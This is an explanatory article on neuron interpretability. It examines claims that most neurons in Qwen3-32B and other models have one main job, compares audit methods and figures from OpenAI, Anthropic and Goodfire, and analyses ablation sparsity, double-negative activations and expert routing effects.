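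They also considered that the words might still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, that conjoined neurons might make packing concepts together more efficient, as in superposition, or that the links were coincidences. Cammarata took his alternative to superposition from this passage, which lists superposition as one possible cause of the same pattern. He writes that he had not watched neurons grow over training at the time. He has since done so and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

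Ordinary training could produce this kind of growth. Take a simple neuron with one set of incoming weights and an output vector w. Let x be the layer's input, and let r be the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to reduce the model's error. One training step changes the incoming weights by an amount proportional to

(r · w) × s × x

where s is the slope of the activation function at that point. If the neuron's existing output would help, r · w is positive, and the neuron comes to respond more strongly to x. A neuron that already helps to predict what follows "diy" could be useful after "do it yourself" too, and would pick it up for that reason. Nothing in the formula requires the two inputs to look alike. But nothing requires them to be related in a way that people would recognise, either, and an unrelated input could join if the same output happened to help there.

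Cammarata also looked for evidence against his theory. In the retrained copy of the original design, he followed the least readable neurons he could find, and he says they turned out to be "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". He deserves credit for picking the worst neurons instead of the best, but his judgment that the territory was "reasonable" is weaker evidence because he already knew which things shared a neuron.

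### Related offshoots and unrelated jobs

Without a limit on the number of steps, a chain of related concepts can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is plausible, but if every concept has 20 close relatives, two steps can reach up to 400 concepts and three steps up to 8,000.

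Researchers disagree even about simple cases. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* judged neurons by their effect on the model's output and concluded that each corresponds to several, often unrelated concepts. Its example is ships and cars, but both are vehicles, so Cammarata could say the neuron represents one coarse concept. It is much harder to find a link between waste containers and necklaces, which Goh and colleagues mention as triggers of a single CLIP neuron. One could suggest that lipstick and wild boars share a tapering pinkish shape, but only after learning that a neuron responds to both.

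A stricter test is to check the order in which a neuron's responses appear during training. Researchers can save copies of a model as it trains and measure when the neuron first responds to each thing. If "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", the response to "diy" should come first. The researchers would have to write down the proposed chain before looking at the copies, and the theory would fail for that neuron if a later link appeared before the one supposed to lead to it.

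A second test could use raters who don't know which neuron each example came from. They would see a group of inputs that activate one neuron, then choose which of two other groups came from the same neuron. The wrong group would come from a different neuron in the same layer. If unrelated things share neurons, the raters should be right about half the time. They might do worse, because superposition favours combining things that don't occur together, and related things often do. With 100 neurons, guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. The test would show whether the groupings are arbitrary overall, though it wouldn't settle every case.

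Tracing a neuron's inputs is less decisive. Dreyer separates the meanings of a polysemantic neuron by finding the circuit that activates it in each case. If lipstick and boars reached neuron 1929 through the same earlier neurons, that would suggest a shared pattern. Separate circuits would fit both theories, because an offshoot may need its own circuit. For example, a neuron can't detect "do it yourself" through the letters "iy".

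### Beyond a thousand labels

CLIP is an intermediate case because it is an image model but learned from captions that could mention anything. Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of its image side, using generated pictures and the photos and words that most activated each neuron. They judged 38 interpretable, 9 polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 3 not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. That is well below 99%, as one would expect if a wider range of concepts leads to more sharing of neurons, but the older tools may explain some of the gap.

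CLIP models also support the prediction of coarser concepts. Some versions have a neuron for the United Kingdom, while in those without one, the UK seems to be part of a neuron for Europe. Some have several neurons for parts of Africa, while others seem to have just one for the continent. Yet CLIP recognises far more people than it has person neurons. It represents most of them through combinations of neurons, often related ones, so here again a neuron can be both readable and heavily shared. The neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to Mike Pence.

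Language models have to handle many more rare things than an ImageNet classifier, including names, idioms, facts and pieces of code. Elhage and colleagues drew this contrast too, noting that neurons with one clean meaning seemed especially rare in large language models. According to Leiphone, Cammarata answers that better models are easier to interpret, and says he has seen this in older and newer convolutional networks and in transformers. Three kinds of network are limited evidence for a general rule, and a result from a model that sorts photos into a thousand categories can't show how a transformer stores millions of facts. To learn that, his team had to examine a language model's neurons directly.

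## The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's team examined Qwen3-32B, a text model with about 32 billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2025. Cammarata estimates from what he calls preliminary audits that roughly 90% of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In some smaller sets he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

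The 90% includes poles with a main job and several offshoots, because "clean", as Leiphone explains, refers to coherent organisation rather than one job per neuron. The three groups add up to about 100%, which leaves no separate group for poles with two unrelated jobs. The audit may have found no such poles, or Cammarata may count them among the 2–4%. The distinction matters because superposition predicts unrelated jobs, whereas a pole that nobody understands may have a single job that nobody has recognised yet.

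Cammarata gives the figures in his opening summary without saying how many poles his team checked, how they chose them, or who or what judged them. If the sample was random, 90 successes out of 100 would be consistent with a true share of 83% to 94%, and 900 out of 1,000 with 88% to 92%. For the smaller sets, 97 out of 100 would be consistent with 92% to 99%. If the judges were too generous about what counts as one job, the results would be too high whatever the sample size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) announced an outside labelling study to test the 90% figure.

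### Choices that move the number

Cammarata himself lists several choices that affect the percentages. A big one is how weak an activation can be and still count. One of his examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Another is a neuron for Donald Trump, which responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. (He doesn't say which model the Trump neuron belongs to, and CLIP has a similar one.)

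Each of these neurons has one function if only strong activations count. If weak ones count too, the Titanic neuron might have one main function with related ones, or three separate functions, depending on whether the rater groups the ship, other voyages and steam engines together. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things and has less effect on whether the neuron makes sense.

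Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) were more worried about weak activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small language model, they warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if researchers look only at the strongest activations, and that the other meanings appear at weaker ones. Cammarata's 97% comes from strong activations, so it is open to this objection. The objection is more serious if the model relies heavily on weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues later measured that reliance in another model.

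Researchers also have to decide what "strong" means. They can use a percentile, such as the 1% of tokens on which a neuron is most active, or take every token on which it reaches some fraction of its maximum. Suppose a Titanic neuron reaches half its maximum on only 200 of 10 million tokens. The top 1% would contain 100,000 tokens, and those 200 would be just 0.2% of them. The rest would be weaker activations, and the neuron would seem to have no clear meaning. If commas make up 4% of the tokens and are what activates another neuron most, its top 1% would contain only commas, and a rater would never see what else activates it.

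A cut-off set at a fraction of the maximum activation avoids this but can depend on a single unusual token. If most mentions of the Titanic produce an activation of 15 and one odd passage produces 40, a cut-off at half the maximum would exclude most mentions. Cammarata opposes forcing one standard on all neurons and thinks researchers should trust the range and rarity of activations that each neuron has learned. He suspects that percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about. Tigges and colleagues use percentiles and treat activations above the 97th or below the 3rd as the important ones.

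Layer depth matters too, although Cammarata doesn't say in which direction. Suppose 96% of poles in the first half of the layers have one main job, but 84% in the second half do. A sample spread evenly over the layers would give 90%, while one with three quarters of its poles from the first half would give 93%. He also mentions the density of sub-circuits, which presumably means how many separate sets of connections feed into a neuron.

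The remaining choice is what to count as one thing. Cammarata's example is whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The count can also depend, unintentionally, on the tool a researcher uses. His team's tool listed some "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it judged the context only from the text before the activation. A language model predicts the next token, so the word that follows can show what a neuron is for.

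Cammarata says that when his team examines such "unrelated jobs" in depth, they almost always turn out to be something like this. That is a good reason to distrust a crude tool, but re-examining only the poles that failed could bias the audit, because the share that passes can only rise. It would be fairer to examine a sample of the poles that passed just as closely, including their weak activations, and count how many should have failed.

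There is also more than one reasonable test of whether a neuron has one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five that researchers use:

- The neuron activates on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

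The same neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Titanic neuron seems to pass the first if only strong activations count. Whether it passes the fourth depends on how its output affects the model's predictions. If it makes "boat" more likely both in passages about the Titanic and elsewhere, it arguably has one role even though the passages have little in common. Conversely, a neuron could respond to related inputs but contribute to several different predictions. It can also be hard to decide what counts as related. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

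### From poles to neurons

If 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons in which both poles have one main job could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It would be 80% if the other poles all belonged to different neurons, and 90% if they always came in pairs. If the two poles of a neuron are independent, the share is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

A neuron in the 81% may still do two things, one at each pole, so someone who counts by neurons could report from the same results that most neurons do at least two things. Counting by poles makes sense mechanically, but it makes a high score easier to get, and neither of the 2023 studies that Cammarata uses for comparison counted this way.

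The two sides may also be very unequal. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has only negative activations when its gate is open. Its positive side could still have small activations, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. An auditor could call that side "not yet understood", count it as clean because it does so little, or leave it out. If a model has many such neurons, this decision could move the result by several percentage points, and more of the model's neurons would have only one important job.

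Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or 1,638,400 neurons in total, and each neuron has two poles, which makes 3,276,800 poles. The 2–4% of poles that Cammarata's team does not yet understand would be about 66,000 to 131,000. If a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, about 4–8% of neurons have at least one pole that is not yet understood. The 7% of poles with two related jobs would be about another 229,000. These counts do not measure how much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained, because a few thousand poles that affect every token could matter far more than a hundred thousand that are almost never active.

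### Two lower figures from 2023

Cammarata compares the audit with two much lower figures. One of them comes from the OpenAI project he started, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) describe the procedure:

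1. The researchers ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL, in 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and recorded how active each neuron was on each token.
2. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. They then gave GPT-4 the description without the real activations and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
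4. They scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

The average score was 0.15, and scores fell in deeper layers. The score is based on a correlation, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata's figure is about 1.7%, or some 5,200 neurons, which is about five times as high even though both figures come from the same project, with the same model and tools. He describes it as the project's "most generous measure" but doesn't say in his summary what the measure was.

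A low score could result from GPT-4's weakness as an explainer. Its explanations were often too broad and generally worse than people's, and OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain. More capable explainer models produced better scores. This supports Cammarata's view that weak tools made neurons look less readable than they are, although people's explanations also scored poorly. The method also had a limitation much like the one in the Titanic case, because it explained neurons only by the text that activated them and ignored their effects on later computation. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences.

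A high score didn't guarantee a good explanation, either. Bricken and colleagues point out that the scoring mixed the excerpts that activated a neuron most with random ones. If a neuron is rarely active, most random excerpts don't activate it, so GPT-4 could score well just by telling strong activations from zero. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons activated on all the inputs their explanations described, and only on those. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

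The other low figure is the median of 0 out of 14 in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of the study's researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated both neurons and the learned units of a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the neuron's effects on the next token fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. (He could add a point if the effects that didn't fit were clearly separate in size from those that did, but only where the effects fell short of a perfect fit, so 14 remained the maximum.)

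Bricken and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into 11 equal steps from zero to the maximum and sampled evenly from them, to avoid judging neurons by their best examples. They did the same for learned units. Jermyn rated 412 of these intervals across 162 neurons and learned units. The typical neuron scored 0, and the typical interval of a learned unit scored 12. This test is stricter than OpenAI's in some ways, but it depends on one person's judgment. It also makes the neurons look less readable than they are. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used explanations of neurons to pick out the tokens they made more likely. It was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for learned units, compared with 50% for guessing.

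| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | A one-layer research model | Qwen3-32B |
| Neurons in the model | 307,200 | 512 | 1,638,400 |
| What got a score | Whole neurons | Intervals of a neuron's activations | Poles |
| Activations used | Top and random excerpts | Even steps from zero to the maximum | Strong ones for the 97%; not specified for the 90% |
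| Judge | GPT-4 | One researcher | Not named in the summary |
| Result | About 1.7% interpretable | Median of 0 out of 14 | About 90% with one main job |

These results can't show how much neurons have improved, because the model, the tools and the question all changed. OpenAI asked whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, and Anthropic asked how convincing and specific an interpretation was. Cammarata's 90% is based on how many jobs a pole has. A pole could have one main job that everyone recognises, and so count towards the 90%, but score badly on OpenAI's test because its activations are hard to predict. For instance, it might respond to some mentions of ships but not to others.

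Model size could also matter. The Anthropic model had 512 neurons for everything from Korean text to web addresses, while Qwen3-32B has 3,200 times as many. Bricken and colleagues give an example of why, when a model has too few neurons, one neuron might respond to several kinds of input even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

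The mixed neuron does better, and A could just as well share it with C or D. So this example supports Cammarata's point that a polysemantic neuron need not indicate superposition, but it shows that ordinary training can favour an arbitrary mixture. Having more neurons makes such compromises less necessary, though Qwen3-32B has also learned far more than a one-layer model could. OpenAI's method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain, so its results don't suggest that bigger models are automatically easier to read.

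For a proper comparison, researchers would have to apply the same test to old and new models. They could run OpenAI's 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B, with the same explainer model and cut-off, or have Cammarata's team audit GPT-2 XL by pole. The first would show how much the models differ when the tools stay fixed, and the second would show how readable GPT-2 XL's neurons are with 2026 tools. Cammarata's summary doesn't report results from either test.

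### A rough number

Cammarata doesn't want readers to rely heavily on the 90%. He thinks a single "cleanliness" score can give a rough idea of a network's condition, but that nobody should treat it as a precise target or "hold too tightly" to it. He had removed the number from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without one. He would rather treat neurons and circuits according to their depth and role, and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more than how many there are.

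According to Leiphone, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether cleanliness could become a formal metric, and Cammarata replied that it wouldn't be hard. He suggested methods such as controlling activations and running ablations. A formal metric would at least require researchers to choose thresholds before seeing the results. But developers might start training models to score well on it. If the metric ignored weak activations, for example, training could raise a model's score by moving unrelated functions into them.

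He also reports that the results are roughly similar in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. His team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but his summary gives no separate percentages for them. He promised more detail in the companion paper, which Tigges and colleagues published in November. They presented it as a study of a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They focused mainly on a neuron's role in the model's computation and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, which let them replace some of the judgments about "one job" with measurements.

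## How many neurons a language model needs per token

If a neuron's weak activations do almost nothing, a description of it only has to cover the strong ones. That would largely answer the worry that neurons seem to have a single meaning only at their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues tested this in their paper of 10 November 2026. They found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model, predicts text nearly as well when they keep only the most active 8% of the tested neurons for each token.

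The test could have produced evidence against reading individual neurons. A layer with 4,096 neurons could represent a feature by activating every neuron slightly, at 1/64, which gives a vector of length 1. Any 320 of those neurons would carry only about 8% of the signal (320/4,096), so switching off the rest would destroy most of the feature. In a network that worked like this, the meaningful unit would be the pattern across the whole layer, and reading neurons one at a time would be of little use.

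### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each layer has small MLP blocks called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and the layer combines their outputs. As Wojdyla explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026), this design lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. As its name indicates, the model has 35 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active on any one token. It also has a shared expert that processes every token.

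In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. The ablation works as follows:

1. The router picks its experts as usual, and their neurons compute their activations.
2. The researchers rank the 4,096 activations by strength.
3. They keep the strongest 320 and set the other 3,776 to zero.
4. They do this in each layer and for each token, but leave the shared expert alone.
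5. They compare the model's loss with and without the ablation.

The loss rose by 2.9%. This is a small increase given how many activations were removed, especially since removing activations in one layer changes the input to later layers, so errors can build up.

The method may even overstate how many neurons the model needs. Ranking by activation ignores the length of a neuron's output vector. A neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 3 changes the residual stream more than one with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1, but ranks lower. Setting activations to zero also removes any steady background contribution from those neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect, or preserving the background contribution by using each neuron's average activation instead of zero, might achieve the same loss with fewer neurons.

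Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These ranges cover 6% of activations, close to the 8% kept in the ablation, but the ablation compares neurons with each other on one token, while the percentiles compare a neuron's activations across many tokens. A neuron that never becomes very active can be in its own top 3% on a token without being among the strongest 320. Another might be among the strongest 320 on half of all tokens, so a description of its top and bottom 3% would leave out most of its activations that the ablation keeps.

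Sparse neurons were already known. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was on or off. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the other neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Gated neurons like Qwen's rarely have an activation of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off and check that activations below it have little effect.

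### A small rise in an average

For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a lot of text. If a model's average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) falls from 13.5% to 12.8%.

A 2.9% rise in loss can matter more than it seems to, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in quality. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on what it means to explain a network, gives the example of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from only the few before it. It achieves most of the reduction in loss that a large language model does, but its text is far worse. If doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 5%, a 2.9% rise makes the model about as good as one a third smaller. On that assumption, the ablation does real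 damage, though the damage is modest for removing 92% of the activations.

It also matters which tokens the damage falls on. In the example, the loss rises by an average of 0.058 per token. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would be about 330 times lower. The model could write ordinary prose as well as before and still fail wherever it needed an exact name or number. Long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable. If the ablation added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 1,000-token solution would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such mistakes.

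The choice of text affects the average too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend heavily on the prompts and documents used, and that a theory of a model should make predictions in new situations. The post suggests testing models on patterns they have to learn from the prompt, random gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round safety training. A neuron activation that seems dispensable on ordinary web pages might be essential in one of these cases. Researchers could check by running the same ablation on each kind of text and reporting the losses separately.

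### Double-negative activations

Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning in the ablated model with what they call double-negative activations. These are positive but usually small activations from neurons whose gate value (gate · x) and up value (up · x) are both negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so an up value of −2 gives an activation of at most 0.56. A gate value of 3 and an up value of 2 give 5.7, which a double-negative activation could match only with an up value of about −20. Keeping only the strongest activations will therefore discard most double-negative ones, whether or not the model uses them.

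Restoring them likely helps because SiLU's output still carries information when the gate value is negative. SiLU turns a gate value of −1 into −0.27 and a gate value of −5 into −0.03. If the up value is −4 in both cases, the activations are about 1.1 and 0.13, so the two inputs still produce different activations. Setting both to zero erases the difference. One difference of this size may not matter, but thousands of neurons could each contribute one.

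*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models use this region. It studies a small class of neurons, called Wasserstein neurons, that help a model tell similar inputs apart. Removing these neurons makes the model collapse. Especially in early layers, they separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative values before the activation function. In a gated neuron, that value is gate · x.

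Kong and colleagues then set only the negative values of a few Wasserstein neurons to zero. The model's predictions became much worse, and its scores on two grammar tests fell sharply. They did the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to worsen the predictions by the same amount. This left grammar largely intact but did more harm than the first change on tests unrelated to grammar. The model therefore uses the negative values of Wasserstein neurons particularly for grammar.

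This supports the general mechanism but not the particular result about reasoning. The experiment concerned grammar, and it removed negative gate values regardless of the sign of the up value, so it doesn't isolate double negatives.

Double negatives also complicate the idea that researchers can ignore weak activations. The sum of a neuron's gate and up vectors is the direction that activates its positive pole most strongly, and a double negative occurs when the input points roughly the opposite way. Both kinds of input make the neuron push the residual stream in the same direction, but the double negative activates it only weakly. A description based on the strongest activations would miss this weak trigger, as it would for the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo-7B. If the model's reasoning depends on such activations, an explanation of that reasoning can't simply leave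 out the range from the 3rd to the 97th percentile.

### Larger models use more neurons at once

Cammarata makes claims about models of up to trillions of parameters, but the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published a test of 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It let the loss rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, whereas Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss.

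In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

| Family | Smallest to largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
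| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token falls, but the number needed rises. The smallest model needs 37.9% of its roughly 37,000 neurons, or about 14,000. The largest needs 21.5% of its roughly 1.33 million, or about 286,000. The total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls to 0.57 of what it was, so the number needed grows about 20.5-fold.

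The result limits how far finer division of concepts can explain why larger models might be easier to read. As Cammarata's image models grow, many neurons for specific cars replace a single neuron for many kinds of car. If larger language models only divided the same concepts more finely, each token would need one specific neuron in place of each general one. The total would still be about 14,000 neurons per token, or about 1% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model. The actual share is about 20 times as high, so that model also uses many more neurons at once. It may track more properties of each token or carry out more steps. Some of the increase could come from having more layers, which inneratom-ai found to be the main reason for a similar rise between two mixture-of-experts Granite models.

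The fixed percentage also makes the test slightly harder for larger models. They usually have lower losses, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large one's is 2, the small model's loss can rise by at most 0.087 and the large one's by 0.058. If the large model's loss could also rise by 0.087, it would need fewer neurons, though it's hard to know how many fewer without the full curve of loss against neurons kept.

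The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who wants to understand everything a model does on a token. Spending one second on each of 286,000 neurons would take about 80 hours for a single token. But researchers need to describe each neuron only once, and software can look up the descriptions. A narrower question may also involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be sparse and still represent a model's behaviour faithfully.

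Needing many neurons doesn't by itself mean that a model's neurons are tangled. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The figures in inneratom-ai's post *LLMs are not already clean* are evidence only against the idea that larger models need few neurons. They don't measure whether each pole has one main job, which is what Cammarata mostly means by "clean".

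### The shared expert and the router

inneratom-ai also questioned the figure of 8% for Goodfire's own model. That figure leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps to about 18%. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer. With 512, for example, the model would keep 320 + 512 = 832 neurons out of 4,608, which is 18%.

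But 18% overestimates what the model needs, because it assumes that every neuron in the shared expert is necessary. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit. That is an average of about 550 neurons per layer, compared with 320 in the original result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still needs a smaller share than the largest Gemma model, even though its share is calculated only from active neurons, after the router has excluded most of the experts.

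The other problem is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. Neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Suppose a neuron responds to any noun, and the router sends its expert mostly text about animals. Its strongest activations will be on "dog", "horse" and "whale", and it will look like an animal detector because the router sent it few other nouns.

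To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar data points. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters as within the router's groups. Much of their apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the narrow range of tokens in each group.

How much this matters depends on what the description is for. The router determines which tokens reach the neuron when the model runs, so "responds to animals" can accurately describe what the neuron does in practice. It would be a poor description of the neuron's own weights, and it could fail if an unusual prompt made the router send different tokens. The neuron would then respond to nouns unrelated to animals.

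inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the router may explain less of the selectivity there. Nor can a router explain Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model. inneratom-ai asked Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes, but a day after publication nobody had commented on the post.

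### Sparse activity and superposition

Even perfect sparsity would be compatible with superposition. A layer could have 4,096 neurons and 40,960 unrelated features, each of which strongly activates ten random neurons. If 32 features are present on a token, they activate at most 320 neurons. Keeping only the strongest 320 would then not raise the loss, so the layer would pass Goodfire's ablation. But each neuron would take part in 100 unrelated features on average, so someone reading a single neuron would see a meaningless mixture, even though a later layer could still recognise each feature from its set of ten neurons.

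A readable network could also fail the test. A neuron that detects French text might be active on every token of a French novel, and others might track the tense, the tone or whether a quotation is still open. A layer with enough broad neurons like these would need thousands of them at once, even though each had a simple description.

The ablation is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't rely on faint activity across most of a layer, which would be one kind of tangle. It also means that a description has to cover less of a neuron's behaviour, apart from exceptions such as double negatives. It doesn't show whether a single neuron's strong activations have anything in common. Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. To show this, they had to group each neuron's activations by their role in the computation and check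 whether written descriptions could predict those activations.

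## Whether a short description predicts a neuron

Tigges and colleagues name three ways their study could have shown that single neurons are the wrong thing to read. Neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, so that the meaningful units would be groups of neurons or directions across them. A neuron's extreme activations might fall on inputs too varied for any short description. Or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron fires. They tested the first possibility with the ablation that raised the loss by only 2.9%. To test the other two, they traced what Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses each neuron for, then had AI agents describe neurons and checked the descriptions against new cases.

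### From topics to roles

Researchers usually start with the passages that activate a neuron most and look for a common topic. Tigges and colleagues treat the topic as secondary. They ask which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, because passages with nothing obvious in common can still be part of one computation. For the Titanic neuron, that computation is predicting the word "boat".

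This kind of tracing is possible because the vector that reaches a neuron is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote to the residual stream, apart from a rescaling step. If an earlier neuron has activation a and output vector down, its direct contribution to the later neuron's gate value is

a × (gate · down)

and the same formula with the up vector gives its contribution to the up value. The later neuron in turn affects the neurons after it in the same way. For any one strong activation, a researcher can therefore list the largest contributions on both sides. Attention complicates this by moving information between tokens, and many effects are indirect, so in practice researchers rely on attribution tools that estimate how much each unit mattered. A Chinese news report, DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), says that agents working for Cammarata's team examined up to 100,000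 attribution graphs, which are maps of such contributions.

The units that matter for one activation form what Tigges and colleagues call a subcircuit. They cluster a neuron's subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode, a group of cases in which the neuron plays the same role. Here is an invented example with three activations of one neuron and the contributions of three earlier neurons, which detect Denver, mountains and storms:

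| Activation | Denver | Mountains | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 |

One common measure of similarity is the cosine, the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0.92 for A and B, 0.13 for A and C, and 0.20 for B and C. The neuron has two modes if we group activations whose similarity is above 0.5, three if the cut-off is 0.95, and one if it is 0.1. The count also depends on how much weight the outputs get. If all three activations made the same next word more likely, comparing only outputs would give a single mode. Someone still has to judge what counts as one thing, but using modes makes it possible to apply the same judgment to every neuron, which is hard for a person reading passages.

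Tigges and colleagues sort neurons into those with one mode, those where one mode has overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest, and those where several modes matter. A majority of neurons fall into the first two groups. They report that neurons in the third group have only a small number of modes that matter.

This result doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate that nine in ten poles have one main job, because a majority could be anything above half. It also describes neurons rather than individual poles. If the clustering combines activations from both poles, a neuron with two equally important and unrelated poles has at least two modes. The result would then suggest that, in most neurons, either only one pole matters much or both have the same role.

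Ranking modes by their total effect can hide rare ones. Suppose one in 500 of the Colorado neuron's strong activations belongs to its rare Tornado mode. A random sample of 50 strong activations would have a 90% chance of including no tornado case, and a sample of 1,000 would still have a 14% chance of missing the mode. If each tornado activation affected the model's output ten times as much as a Colorado one, the Tornado mode would still account for only 2% of the neuron's total effect. "Mostly Colorado" would therefore be a fair summary of the neuron, but it would be little help to someone trying to find out why the model gave a wrong answer about tornadoes.

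Colorado has tornadoes, so this may be the sort of offshoot Cammarata expects. A researcher could check whether the neuron also responds to tornadoes in Bangladesh. If it did, the link to Colorado would look weaker, although the neuron might have responded to Colorado's tornadoes first and later generalised to all tornadoes.

The paper grants that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", with more than one meaning, and two case studies look at how the model distinguishes those meanings. The model could do this with a later neuron that fires only when the Colorado neuron and a storm detector are both strongly active.

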